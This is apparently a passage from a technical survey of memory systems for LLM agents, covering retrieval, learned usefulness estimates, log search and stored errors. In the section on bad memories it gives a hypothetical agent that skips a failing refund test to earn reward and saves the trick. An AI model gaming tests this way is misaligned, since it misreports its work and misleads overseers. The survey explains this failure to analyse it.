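1. A language model reads the trajectory and the result and plans what to learn. It is supposed to leave out passing details, such as the fact that one particular cabinet was closed.
2. The model writes or revises the code, after rereading any existing code that the change affects.
3. A program runs every procedure file against the new object definitions. If any file fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. OCM saves the update only when all the files run.

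In later tasks, the agent sees a short index of classes and functions, and can open the source code of any that look relevant.

The check in the third step catches contradictions between pieces of code, but not false beliefs. For example, OCM could write valid Python that encodes the false belief that clearing the cache makes a database accept connections. The paper acknowledges that a successful run doesn't prove the knowledge correct.

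The paper also compared OCM with the older systems on three benchmarks, using GPT-4.1-mini throughout. In ScienceWorld, agents carry out simple science experiments in a text-based world, and in PlanCraft they do crafting tasks modelled on Minecraft. Agents did the tasks one after another and could update their memories after each. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed.

| Method | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | PlanCraft |
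|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20.8 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Reflexion | 32.2 | 30.6 | 47.0 |
| ExpeL | 30.2 | 60.1 | 36.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 33.6 | 37.3 | 29.9 |
| OCM | 34.8 | 41.7 | 49.6 |

OCM had the best average rank, and its agents attempted the fewest impossible actions on ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, but no form of memory was best on every benchmark. ExpeL doubled the success rate on ALFWorld but lowered it on PlanCraft. Workflows did even worse on PlanCraft, where success on tasks of medium difficulty fell from 40% to 5%. This is probably because each crafting task needs its own sequence of steps, so a workflow from an earlier task can mislead the agent, while household tasks are much more alike. On ScienceWorld, OCM and Agent Workflow Memory differed by about two of the roughly 150 tasks, too few to show that code is better than text.

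### How general a lesson should be

An agent can also store a lesson that is correct but too specific to reuse. *ARCMEMO* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For example, in one puzzle A and B together might lead to C, and in another D might lead to E. A new puzzle might combine these parts so that B leads to E. If the agent had stored each solution whole, it would have to separate B from A before using it.

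Ho and colleagues' system, ArcMemo, stores the parts separately, and they tried two ways of writing them. In the looser format, each entry describes a situation and suggests what to do in it. Some of these entries were still too specific. One combined counting, drawing columns and sorting, so it would be awkward to use in a puzzle that needed only sorting.

The stricter format treats each idea like a function in a program, with defined inputs and outputs. For example, "sort objects" takes as an input another function that determines what to sort by, so a single entry covers many kinds of sorting. Before writing an entry, the model turns the solution into pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, to keep minor details out of memory. The model also gets a compressed version of the existing entries, so it can revise them instead of adding near-duplicates.

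ArcMemo raised the score on ARC-AGI-1 from 55.17 to 59.33. It was the only memory design in the comparison that beat the version without memory at every amount of computation tested. The gain is modest, but these puzzles seldom repeat, so the agent can't look up an old solution. ArcMemo's entries are also abstract, which makes it harder for the model to recognise when one applies.

*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) stores both specific and general memories for an agent that moves between environments. A language model adds each new trajectory to an existing group that follows the same workflow, or starts a new group if none does. A group can include trajectories from quite different environments. The model then writes a general skill for each group. In a new task, the agent reads a few similar trajectories from the same environment, which contain the exact commands, along with the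 skills for their groups.

A group can become too mixed to yield a useful skill. To detect this, LifeMem scales the embedding of each trajectory to a length of 1, averages the embeddings and measures the length of the average:

R = | (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n) / n |

R is 1 if all the embeddings point the same way, about 0.71 for two at right angles, and 0 for two pointing in opposite directions. LifeMem splits a group when its size exceeds a set limit and its R is below a threshold.

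Across ten environments, GPT-4o-mini averaged 28.84% without memory, 39.18% with Synapse (an earlier method that retrieves whole trajectories), 41.85% with ExpeL and 44.13% with LifeMem. Qiu and colleagues also measured how GPT-4o-mini's score on each task changed between the point when it had just learned the task and the end of the sequence. Scores fell by an average of 7.04% with Synapse and rose by 5.66% with LifeMem. Synapse deletes nothing, but as the store fills up with trajectories from other environments, the right ones become harder to find.

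Memory still lowered some scores. On web browsing, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp scored 48.07% without memory and between 32% and 35% with each of the four memory methods. GPT-4.1 also produced 2,310 of the stored trajectories, so GPT-4o-mini may have gained partly by copying a stronger model rather than by learning from its own past.

### Scoring how an attempt went

All these systems learn mainly from whether an attempt succeeded. But an agent can succeed after a long detour, or fail at the last step of an otherwise good attempt. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed scoring the quality of a trajectory as well as its outcome, in a system called TQG-Exp. Each trajectory τ gets a loss, where lower is better:

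L(τ) = (1 − y) + (1 − PQ(τ))

Here y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. PQ, the process quality, depends on the number of steps, invalid actions, loops of repeated actions and how early the first error came. A clean success with a PQ of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1, a clumsy success with a PQ of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and a failure that came close, with a PQ of 0.7, has a loss of 1.3. If PQ lies between 0 and 1, it affects the ranking within successes and within failures but never puts a failure ahead of a success.

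TQG-Exp uses these losses to decide which attempts to learn from. It favours clean successes and compares them with informative failures or wasteful successes. A language model then writes notes from the comparison, some about one task and others about a whole type of task.

The losses also help to measure whether a note is any good. For each training task, the agent makes one group of attempts with retrieved notes and another without. The benefit A is the loss of the group without notes minus the loss of the group with them, after scaling. The program then moves the note's utility u a fraction β of the way towards A, much as Neural Episodic Control updates its stored values:

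u ← (1 − β)u + βA

Comparing the agent's performance with and without a note avoids crediting an irrelevant note that happened to be in the context window when the agent succeeded. If the agent does equally well without the note, the note gets little or no credit. But the comparison requires extra attempts at every training task, and it works only where the agent can repeat a task under the same conditions.

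Process quality is also a crude measure of whether the agent was on the right track. In the failed attempt at the payments bug, the commands that rewrote the networking module were all valid and the agent didn't need to repeat any of them, so the attempt could score quite well apart from its length. Finding the mistaken theory behind it still takes a model that understands what happened.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The table gives average success rates in percent, with two different models.

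| Method | What the agent reads | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 58.20 | 57.27 |
| ReasoningBank | Short lessons | 59.65 | 62.18 |
| MemRL | Whole trajectories | 80.83 | 76.41 |
| TQG-Exp | Notes and successful trajectories | 85.33 | 84.96 |

TQG-Exp did best, but it differs from MemRL in several ways besides scoring quality, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the scoring. The gap is larger between ReasoningBank, which shows the agent only lessons, and the other two methods, which show it whole trajectories. ReasoningBank even scored slightly below the agent without memory on WebShop, with both models. MemRL also learns which memories to retrieve, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, these benchmarks contain many tasks of the same few types, so a lesson is unlikely to help more than an old solution to nearly the same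 task.

Transcripts look less useful in ordinary software work. theahura (2026) reports in *Agentics* that letting agents search their past sessions didn't help on coding tasks when they had other sources of context. Processing the transcripts automatically to improve that context didn't help much either, unless a person took part. The finding is more credible because theahura's company had built a product on the assumption that transcripts would be useful. A plausible explanation is that the code already contains most of the useful results of a coding session. After the second attempt at the payments bug, for example, the corrected refund code is on disk, and the transcript adds little besides the fact about Redis.

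In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) argues for storing raw records. According to Kumar, an agent that searches its own event logs gets the best results on all major memory benchmarks, and strong models gain nothing further from notes written in an offline review. Kumar thinks an agent should put off summarising until it has a question to answer, because before then it has to guess what information it will need. Kumar wrote the post for Hatchery, a company with its own memory system, and compared that system with other kinds of memory. Kumar's findings don't contradict theahura's, because theahura's agents could already read other useful material.

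### Are failures worth storing?

In principle, remembering failures can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs to succeed. In the ten-step problem, an agent that remembers which action ended each attempt never repeats a wrong choice. It guesses wrong at about five of the ten steps, so it succeeds on its sixth attempt on average, compared with 1,024 attempts for an agent that learns nothing until its first success.

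This works because each failure can be traced to a single action, unlike the failed attempt at the payments bug. Ho and colleagues expected failed attempts to contain useful information, but left them out of ArcMemo because they considered working out where an attempt had gone wrong an open problem and didn't want to carry mistakes forward.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how adding failed attempts to three kinds of memory changed success rates on WebArena's 187 shopping tasks. The rate rose from 46.5% to 49.7% for ReasoningBank, which stores lessons, and from 40.6% to 41.7% for Synapse, which stores trajectories. It fell from 44.4% to 42.2% for Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures, probably because a procedure extracted from a failed attempt repeats the steps that failed, while a lesson can warn against them. But the differences are small. ReasoningBank completed six more tasks,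 Synapse two more and Agent Workflow Memory four fewer.

ExpeL draws its lessons from both successes and failures, while a newer method called AutoSkill uses only successes. In Qiu and colleagues' results, ExpeL's average score was higher with all three models tested, by between 3.2 and 8.6 percentage points. The two methods differ in other respects too, so learning from failures may account for only part of the gap.

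Some failures are useful because they permanently rule something out. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* quotes notes that Claude Opus 4.6 kept while playing the video game Pokémon Red. In one, the model recorded that a wall was solid along its whole length, which it had learned by trying to get through. The wall won't change, so the note will save the agent from searching there again. An earlier model had written down general observations, such as that Weedle, a caterpillar-like creature in the game, is poisonous. Notes about failures are less reliable in software, where someone may repair a broken server the next day and make the note wrong.

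Ouyang and colleagues added failures to a memory of successes. Anthropic tried the reverse and had Claude store nothing but failures.

### Anthropic's note-taking experiments

Anthropic published the results in November 2026. The main experiment used a task from the benchmark Continual Learning Bench, in which Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, Claude finds out the correct answer and can write notes. Every question starts in a new session, and only the folder of notes carries over.

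According to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), a Korean account of the study, memory raised the average reward from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5, from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5 and from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5. Opus 5 gained the most and had the lowest score without memory. The three models' scores with memory are so close that they may be approaching a limit of the task.

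To learn from a wrong answer, a model has to record it, guess the cause, test the guess and write a rule for next time. According to 机器之心, models differed in how many of these steps they completed. Sonnet 4.6 stopped after guessing the cause and left scattered files of untested ideas. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes in a single reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete all four steps. Most of its entries contained a rule, the evidence for it, answers to earlier questions and warnings about pitfalls.

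Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 did this after Anthropic had told them only that a memory folder was available. Anthropic then added specific rules for taking notes, one at a time. When the rule was to record only failures, both models lost most of the gain from memory.

This shows that the models' records of success were valuable. It does not show whether their records of failure also helped, because the rule removed only the successes. The rule may have done so much damage for two reasons. The questions are all about one database, so a correct answer probably contains facts that help with later questions, such as which table holds which data. A model that improves also has fewer failures to write about, so under this rule it adds less to its notes just when it has found methods that work.

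Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering in less than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its guesses explicitly, its score nearly doubled. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports scores of 0.364 and 0.641 for an older model given more explicit instructions, which is probably the same result. If so, Sonnet 4.6 with memory did about as well as Opus 5.5 without it.

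The instruction to Sonnet 4.6 combined two changes, so it's unclear how much of the result came from reading the notes and how much from writing better ones. Still, the result shows that a memory can fail because the agent doesn't open it. The best instructions also seem to depend on the model. Opus 5 did worse with the failures-only rule than with its own judgement, while Sonnet 4.6 needed the instruction it was given.

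The second experiment used Pokémon Red, in which players explore a large map and earn badges by beating gym leaders. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Fable 5 had ten files, including a summary file outside its two folders, and had won four badges. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) reports notes of about 978,000 characters for Sonnet 3.7 and 43,400 for Fable 5.

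Sonnet 3.7 created a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. Much of this soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its time on its notes. Near the end, it began its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game. Fable 5 left out whatever the screen would show anyway, such as its money and position. It saved what it would otherwise have to work out again: current goals, routes, plans for gym battles and rules it had tested.

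Even one of Fable 5's better-looking notes may be wrong. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, the model waited longer between button presses and caught it on the next throw. It wrote a rule to change the timing after more than three failures. But catching a creature depends partly on chance, so that throw might have worked anyway. To test the rule, the model would have needed to compare many throws with and without the longer wait.

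The number of badges is weak evidence of the notes' value, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have won more badges even without notes. The comparison also covers only one playthrough by each model, and Anthropic chose the game, the models and the examples. A company's study of a few runs of its own models can show that a behavior occurs, such as an agent spending 17 steps tidying files, but not how often it occurs or whether other companies' models behave the same way. As 박정환 notes, the study's experiments also differ in their models, data and scoring, so they can't be combined into a general ranking of memory designs.

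The database results are stronger evidence because Anthropic compared each model with itself and changed one rule at a time. Anthropic could run a similar test in Pokémon Red by starting Sonnet 3.7 with the ten files that Fable 5 wrote, and Fable 5 with Sonnet 3.7's 413. If Sonnet 3.7 still won only one badge, the difference would come mostly from how well the models play, not from what they store.

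## Finding the right memory when it is needed

Sonnet 3.7's 413 files on Pokémon Red may have held many useful facts, but the model could use one only if it found the right file in time. In the formula for how often a mistake recurs, r is the chance that the agent retrieves a note that exists. In most agents with a memory, a separate program finds memories by comparing texts. Some newer designs also use results to learn which memories help, and others let the agent search its own records.

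### Ranking memories by similarity

In standard retrieval, a program embeds the current situation, usually the task description, the latest observation or both. It ranks the stored items by cosine similarity to that embedding and pastes the text of the top few, often three to five, into the context window.

The text that the program searches can differ from the text that the agent reads. *MemRL* stores each memory with an embedding of the request that led to it. It compares new requests with these embeddings and gives the agent the stored experience, so a short request can retrieve a long record.

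Many systems refine the ranking. The system in *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Zhang, 2026) adds a keyword score that gives more weight to rare words, so a match on "Redis" counts for more than a match on "test". The system in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (Luo, 2026) adds reranking, in which a second model judges how well each promising item fits the query and reorders the items accordingly.

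### Similar is not the same as useful

Suppose the coding agent has saved the note "If the tests fail with 'connection refused', start Redis." Weeks later, it runs the same tests on the company's live server, and they fail with the same message. An engineer has stopped Redis on purpose while restoring a backup, and starting it could ruin the restore. The agent should leave Redis alone, which is the opposite of what it did on Monday. But the message is the same, so its embedding is too, and the note scores 0.93, as it did on Tuesday.

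Retrieval can also miss a relevant note when two problems have the same cause but are described in different words. Suppose a customer complains that the invoice page shows last month's figures. The code is fine, but the figures refresh only while a background service is running, and nobody has started it. An agent that begins by editing the invoice code repeats Monday's mistake. The complaint mentions neither tests nor connections, so in the three-number embedding from the earlier example, which covered testing, network connections and databases, it might be (0, 0, 2). The Redis note, (2, 2, 1), scores 2 / (2 × 3) ≈ 0.33. The note on testing the nightly database backups, (10, 0, 24), scores 48 / (2 × 26) ≈ 0.92, so the agent gets the backup note. A real embedding would capture more of the connection than three numbers can, but it would still give more weight to a shared subject than to a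 shared cause.

These two failures need different remedies. In the live-server case, embedding more of the situation, such as which machine the agent is working on, would help, though a few extra words may not change the score much. The invoice case needs a memory that the program can find by the trap it describes. Qiu and colleagues grouped LifeMem's trajectories by workflow instead of wording for this reason. However, LifeMem still finds a group through a trajectory that resembles the current task, so the task's wording has to match something in the group.

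Liao (2026), in *Agents Don't Need Memory. They Need Documentation*, adds that a similarity score doesn't show which memory is correct or current. Luo and colleagues similarly write in their survey that a memory can go out of date and still be just as close in meaning to the query.

### When to retrieve, and how much

An agent that searches its memory only at the start of a task has little more than the request to search with. If Tuesday's request was to fix an error in large refunds, it contained nothing about Redis. The useful cue, "connection refused", appeared only when the agent ran the tests. A program that searched again at that step would have found the note.

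Searching at every step takes little computation, but it adds text to the context window and makes the agent more likely to retrieve a misleading memory. TQG-Exp, the system by Zhang and colleagues, retrieves notes about particular tasks once per task and notes about a whole type of task at every step. *Memento*, whose agent answers research questions with web tools, retrieves whenever the agent makes or revises its plan. A compromise with fewer searches would be to search at the start and again after any failed action.

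The first retrieved item seems to bring most of the benefit. *Memento* reports that the agent's answers matched the reference answers, as judged by another model, 72.2% of the time with no past cases in view, 77.9% with one, 78.5% with four and 78.1% with 32. Extra cases therefore mostly wasted tokens but did little harm. *MemRL* also found a middle setting best on a set of hard computer-science questions, where three memories worked better than one or five.

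The right memory becomes harder to find as the store grows. Suppose an agent retrieves only the five highest-scoring memories, and one irrelevant memory in a thousand scores higher than the right one. In a store of 1,000 memories, about one will rank above the right memory, so the agent still retrieves it. If the store grows to 10,000, about ten will rank above it, and the agent does not retrieve it.

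The size of this effect varies. The 7.04% loss that Qiu and colleagues found for Synapse, which retrieves whole trajectories, was with GPT-4o-mini. The loss was 2.24% with Qwen3-32b and only 0.60% with DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, so some models seem to cope better with imperfect retrieval. Adding memories also does less harm when they are plainly different from the existing ones. *MemRL* merged a store of operating-system tasks with one of database tasks. Success on the operating-system tasks moved from 78.8% to 78.4%, and success on the database tasks stayed at 96.0%.

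A program can also decline to retrieve anything. MemRL ignores memories below a minimum similarity, set so that only about the closest fifth of task pairs in a benchmark would pass. If no memory passes, the agent works without any. On average, tasks that the agent had previously solved made up 4.1% of the failures in each round with the full system, and 7.3% when both the minimum and a step that puts the scores on a common scale were removed.

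### Learning which memories help

Similarity is only a guess about usefulness, and an agent can check the guess against results. It gives each memory an estimate Q of how well things go when it uses that memory, and adjusts the estimate after each attempt:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the result, such as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and α is the step size. Neural Episodic Control applies the same kind of update to an action in a game, while this one applies to the choice of which memory to read.

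Suppose the tests fail with "connection refused" and the store holds two candidates. Memory A, about raising the connection timeout, has a similarity of 0.9. Memory B, about starting Redis, has 0.8. Both estimates start at 0.5, and α is 0.5. If similarity and usefulness count equally, A leads by 0.70 to 0.65. The agent tries A and fails, then on another attempt tries B and succeeds:

- A: Q = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25, so its score is (0.9 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.575
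- B: Q = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75, so its score is (0.8 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.775

The ranking has reversed after one try of each.

*MemRL* uses this update but a slightly different score. It first picks five or ten candidates by similarity. Then it rescales similarity and estimated usefulness across the candidates, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and adds the two with equal weight. If A and B are the only candidates, both score 0 however large the gaps between them, because A is one standard deviation above the mean in similarity and one below it in usefulness, and B is the reverse. Adding a third memory, with a similarity of 0.7 and a usefulness estimate of 0.5 that has not yet been updated, breaks the tie. The scores become 0 for A, 0.61 for B and −0.61 for the third memory.

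MemRL's estimates start at 0 and its step size α is 0.3, so one success raises an estimate to 0.3, two raise it to 0.51, and it takes seven in a row to pass 0.9. The estimate keeps fluctuating even after many results, and its long-run variance can be up to α / (2 − α) times the variance of the results. For a memory that works half the time, the estimate typically strays about 0.21 from the true value of 0.5, so a good memory can rank below a worse one after a little bad luck.

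A more basic limitation is that MemRL keeps a single number for each memory, which tends towards the average result over all the tasks for which the agent retrieves it. Suppose the Redis note always helps on the developer's machine and always does harm on the live server. If both situations are equally common, its estimate will stay near 0.5, which is wrong in both places. The agent can use these single estimates to filter out bad memories, but not to judge when a good one applies.

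*Memento* can, at least in principle. Its theory includes an update like the one above, but the version in its experiments has no separate estimate for each memory. A small neural network takes the situation s and a stored case c and predicts Q(s, c), the probability that the case will lead to success there. After each attempt, training reduces this loss:

−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

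If the network predicted 0.8, the loss is 0.22 after a success and 1.61 after a failure, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The program then retrieves the cases with the highest predictions, with no separate term for similarity. With enough examples, such a network could learn that the Redis note helps on one machine and not on the other.

### How much the learned estimates add

*MemRL* tested its method on repeated tasks, which the agent went through ten times, and on unseen tasks, which the agent attempted with a frozen memory store built up on other tasks. The table gives average success rates in percent, over five benchmarks for the repeated tasks and four for the unseen ones. MemP is an earlier system that stores procedures but doesn't learn which ones help.

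| Method | Repeated tasks, last round | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 63.1 | 70.9 |
| Retrieval by similarity | 67.9 | 76.5 |
| MemP | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| MemRL | 77.2 | 79.4 |

The results on unseen tasks are better evidence, because on repeated tasks an agent can retrieve its own earlier answer to the same question, and trying again helps even without memory. Ten independent attempts without memory solved 74.3% of the tasks at least once, compared with 79.8% for MemRL over its ten rounds. On unseen tasks, most of the gain came from having a memory at all, and adding learned usefulness to retrieval by similarity gained another 2.9 points. On ALFWorld's household tasks, that meant 137 successes out of 140 instead of 133.

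The benefit can be much larger where there is more room to improve. The weaker GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 31.4% of the same 140 tasks both without memory and with MemP, and on 45.7% with MemRL. *MemRL* also varied the weights on similarity and usefulness, and equal weights worked best. Performance levelled off early with similarity alone and was erratic with usefulness alone.

Zhang and colleagues later ran both MemRL and MemP. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MemP averaged about 14 points less than MemRL. On WebShop, MemP scored 36.33%, below the 42.33% without any memory, while MemRL reached 73.67%. With Qwen3.5-Flash, the average gap was about 5 points, and MemP was slightly ahead on ScienceWorld. MemRL's average advantage therefore held up when another group tested it, but these runs don't show how much of it came from the learned estimates, because MemRL also gives the agent whole trajectories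 while MemP gives it procedures.

The estimates predict success well. The agent succeeded on 21.5% of tasks when it used memories with the lowest estimates, and on 88.1% when it used those with the highest. But a memory retrieved mainly on easy tasks will get a high estimate even if it contributes nothing. When the agent reads several memories at once, they are also all scored on the same result, and *MemRL* describes how to divide credit between them as an open problem. TQG-Exp accounts for easy tasks by pairing attempts with and without a note, but this requires extra runs.

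Sparse rewards also make it hard to learn which memories help. An agent that almost never succeeds can't learn this from its results, even though it has the most to gain. A weak model solved only about 4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *MemRL* judged that too few successes for stable estimates, so its experiments on the exam used the stronger Gemini-3-pro.

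A new memory is at a disadvantage as well, because it starts at 0 and has to compete with proven ones. TQG-Exp handles this with a bonus for memories it has rarely tried, as in a bandit problem:

c × √(log(1 + N) / (1 + n))

N is the total number of retrievals, n is the number of times this memory has been retrieved, and c sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 retrievals, a memory that has never been retrieved gets ten times the bonus of one retrieved 99 times.

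*Memento*'s comparison suggests a modest role for learning. Over five rounds on a collection of question sets, the agent's score rose from 80.46 to 85.44 with the learned network, from 79.84 to 84.85 with plain similarity, and from 78.65 to 84.47 with no case memory. The memory gave the agent a small lead from the first round, but the improvement between rounds must have come from something else. The memory helped more on three question sets that had contributed no cases to the store, where past cases raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

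### Letting the agent search its own logs

All the methods so far have a program choose what the agent reads. The alternative is to keep the full record of past sessions and let the agent search it with ordinary tools. One such tool is grep, a decades-old command that prints every line of a file that matches a pattern:

```
grep -n "connection refused" sessions/*.log
```

On Tuesday, this would have found Monday's failed tests. The agent could then have read on and seen that the tests ran as soon as Redis started. If the first search finds too much or too little, the agent can change the pattern and try again. If the records are in a database, it can also run queries that don't depend on wording and that a similarity score can't express, such as finding every session in the last month where the tests failed at first and passed later.

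Searching memory uses steps and tokens, and the agent has to guess which words the old record contains. It also has to search well. Letta (2025), a company that sells software for agents with memory, points out that a better search tool doesn't help an agent that can't use it well, for instance because its training included few examples of its use.

Kumar's argument for raw records rests on a comparison Hatchery published on December 2, 2026. It compared specialised memory systems with an agent that could search a log of its own events and query it in SQL, the standard language for databases. According to Kumar, the agent matched or beat the specialised systems on all major memory benchmarks, and did better with stronger models. Kumar contrasts the log with systems such as Mem0, which has a model extract separate facts from each exchange and drops the original wording. Hatchery has a commercial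 interest in the result, since its post also recommends the company's own design, a permanent log with summaries derived from it.

Kumar's claim has two parts, that a memory should keep raw records and that the agent should do the searching. Others have tested both.

The evidence for raw records is strong, at least for conversations. Luo's system finds passages of raw history by similarity, reranks them and passes them to a model. It came first in six of seven combinations of benchmark and model, ahead of the best specialised system by 0.13 to 5.53 points. Even when Luo gave the model everything in the specialised systems' stores, the model answered less accurately than with the raw evidence, so information must have been lost when those systems wrote their memories. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval, on three benchmarks and with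 three models. The memory system scored lower in 90 of the 99 results and usually cost more.

He and colleagues also compared the systems question by question. They call the questions that only the memory system got right its benefit, and the questions that only plain retrieval got right its tax. The same design choice could help on one question and hurt on another. For example, extracting facts can make a scattered detail easy to find, but it can also discard a detail that a later question needs. Adler and Zehavi (2026), in *Storage Is Not Memory*, give the same reason for keeping raw text, but their system uses six layers to search it rather than a simple search.

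In these studies a program does the searching, so they support only half of Kumar's claim. For the other half, Subbiah (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, gave several agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 116 questions about past conversations, which they could search with grep or by embedding. Grep was generally more accurate, but the scores also depended heavily on the software around the model and on how it presented the search results. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) compared eight memory systems with an agent that managed its own plain text files. The agent ranked best overall across five kinds of task, which included long agent tasks as well as conversations. However, it also decided what to save, so the result concerns the agent's control over its memory rather than the use of raw logs.

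Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, come closest to testing both parts together. Their agent, GrepMem, summarises its context when it runs out of room but keeps a complete text log that it can search with patterns. On a test of recall over long inputs, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, while methods that discard information scored at most 21%. On long research sessions with several questions, its lead over a method that only summarises was smaller, at 8.8 points. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with reinforcement learning for each method, so an untrained model of that size might search less well. The log also covers the work in progress, not lessons from earlier tasks.

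These tests make Kumar's result believable, but most of them measure whether a model can answer a question about the past. Such a question usually contains the words to search for, whereas an agent about to repeat a mistake has no question to take them from. By contrast, theahura measured performance on coding tasks and found that agents gained nothing from searching their old transcripts. Liao points out that an agent with a search tool may not know when to use it.

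### An index at the start of each session

A small index, like the one Claude Code loads into every session, partly solves this problem because the agent already has a line about the memory in its context and doesn't have to suspect that the memory exists. Claude Code's index is limited to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, which allows about 125 characters per line when it is full, enough for a short rule and a file name. At about four characters per token, a full index takes up about 6,000 tokens of every session.

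The line's usefulness depends on what it contains. "Redis: see redis.md" helps only an agent that already suspects Redis. "Tests fail with 'connection refused': start Redis, see redis.md" would have worked on Tuesday. "When something suddenly stops working, check that the services it needs are running before editing code" would also have covered the invoice page, where similarity search retrieved the note on backups. This more general line applies to more cases but is less detailed, and the file it points to can supply the missing detail.

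An index has a fixed size, but the memory store can keep growing, so eventually the index can't give every memory its own line. Indexing Sonnet 3.7's 413 files would have taken more than twice the permitted number of lines. The agent can group several memories under one line or leave the rarer ones out, but it can then find the omitted memories only by searching with the right query.

An agent may not act on a memory even after retrieving it. Zhang tested this with 100 scenarios in which the agent had to apply a remembered rule or pattern that the request never mentioned. For example, a user might once have ruled out meetings on Fridays and later ask for the next free slot. Zhang's own system, BRIDGE, saves summaries of blocks of conversation. It did about as well as the best earlier systems on two ordinary memory benchmarks and beat the best one by around six points on a third. But it was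 worse at applying rules than LangMem, which extracts single facts. BRIDGE had found the rule, but the model that read it didn't follow it. LangMem did worse than BRIDGE when the agent had to pick up a pattern from examples, because extracting facts had destroyed the form of the pattern.

Most of BRIDGE's difficulty with rules went away when Zhang displayed the rule more prominently. This supports writing short rules in addition to keeping a raw log, even if the log contains everything. If a search on Tuesday had returned Monday's transcript, with the fix somewhere in its forty steps, the agent might still have started on the networking module.

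## Wrong and outdated memories, and how they are repaired

An agent that finds and follows a bad note can do worse than an agent with no memory. The note also stays in the store, so it can do the same damage in every later session. Notes go bad in four ways, and the coding agent could produce all of them:

- **Wrong when written.** The agent clears a cache just before it starts Redis, and writes "to fix 'connection refused', clear the cache".
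- **Out of date.** The note about starting Redis is correct until the team moves to another database.
- **Applied to the wrong case.** The same note is correct on the developer's machine, but the agent follows it on the live server, where Redis should stay off.
- **Success by gaming the test.** The agent can't fix the refund bug, so it tells the test program to skip the refund test. Everything else passes, the reward is 1, and the agent saves the trick as a method that works.

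Each fault leads to repeated mistakes in a different way. If clearing the cache doesn't help on Tuesday, an agent that trusts its note will look for an additional cause and may write a second wrong note. An outdated note has a long record of success, so the agent has little reason to doubt it. The agent also keeps a note that is right in most places, despite its occasional failures. Skipping the test earns a reward every time, so a system like *MemRL*, which ranks memories by their results, would rank the note about skipping it higher with each use.

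*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) measured how often some of these faults appeared in what two personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, saved after long conversations. When the assistants stored a proposal that nobody had acknowledged, they recorded it as a confirmed fact in 86% to 100% of cases. Hermes kept the old value after a revision in 27% to 47% of cases. When a proposal applied only under certain conditions, OpenJarvis kept the conditions in just 4% to 11% of cases.

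A single false belief can hold an agent back for a long time. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that keep text notes while they learn to build with blocks. After 30 hours, some of these agents performed worse than agents with no experience. One had written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the experimenters erased this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

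### How stored errors spread

Agents tend to copy what they retrieve, including the errors. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. Before each task, a program retrieved one to four records of similar tasks and showed the model what the agent had done in them. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

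They then compared four rules for adding to memory, all starting from the same 100 or 180 records. One agent added nothing, one stored every attempt, and one stored the attempts that a language model judged good. The fourth stored only attempts that matched the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent added | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
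|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every attempt | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Attempts a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing, though for CIC-IoT Agent the difference was only three tasks out of 1,200. Strict selection gave EHRAgent nearly triple the score it had when storing everything, with fewer than half as many records. Selection by the language model's judgement was much less reliable, and for AgentDriver it did worse than storing nothing.

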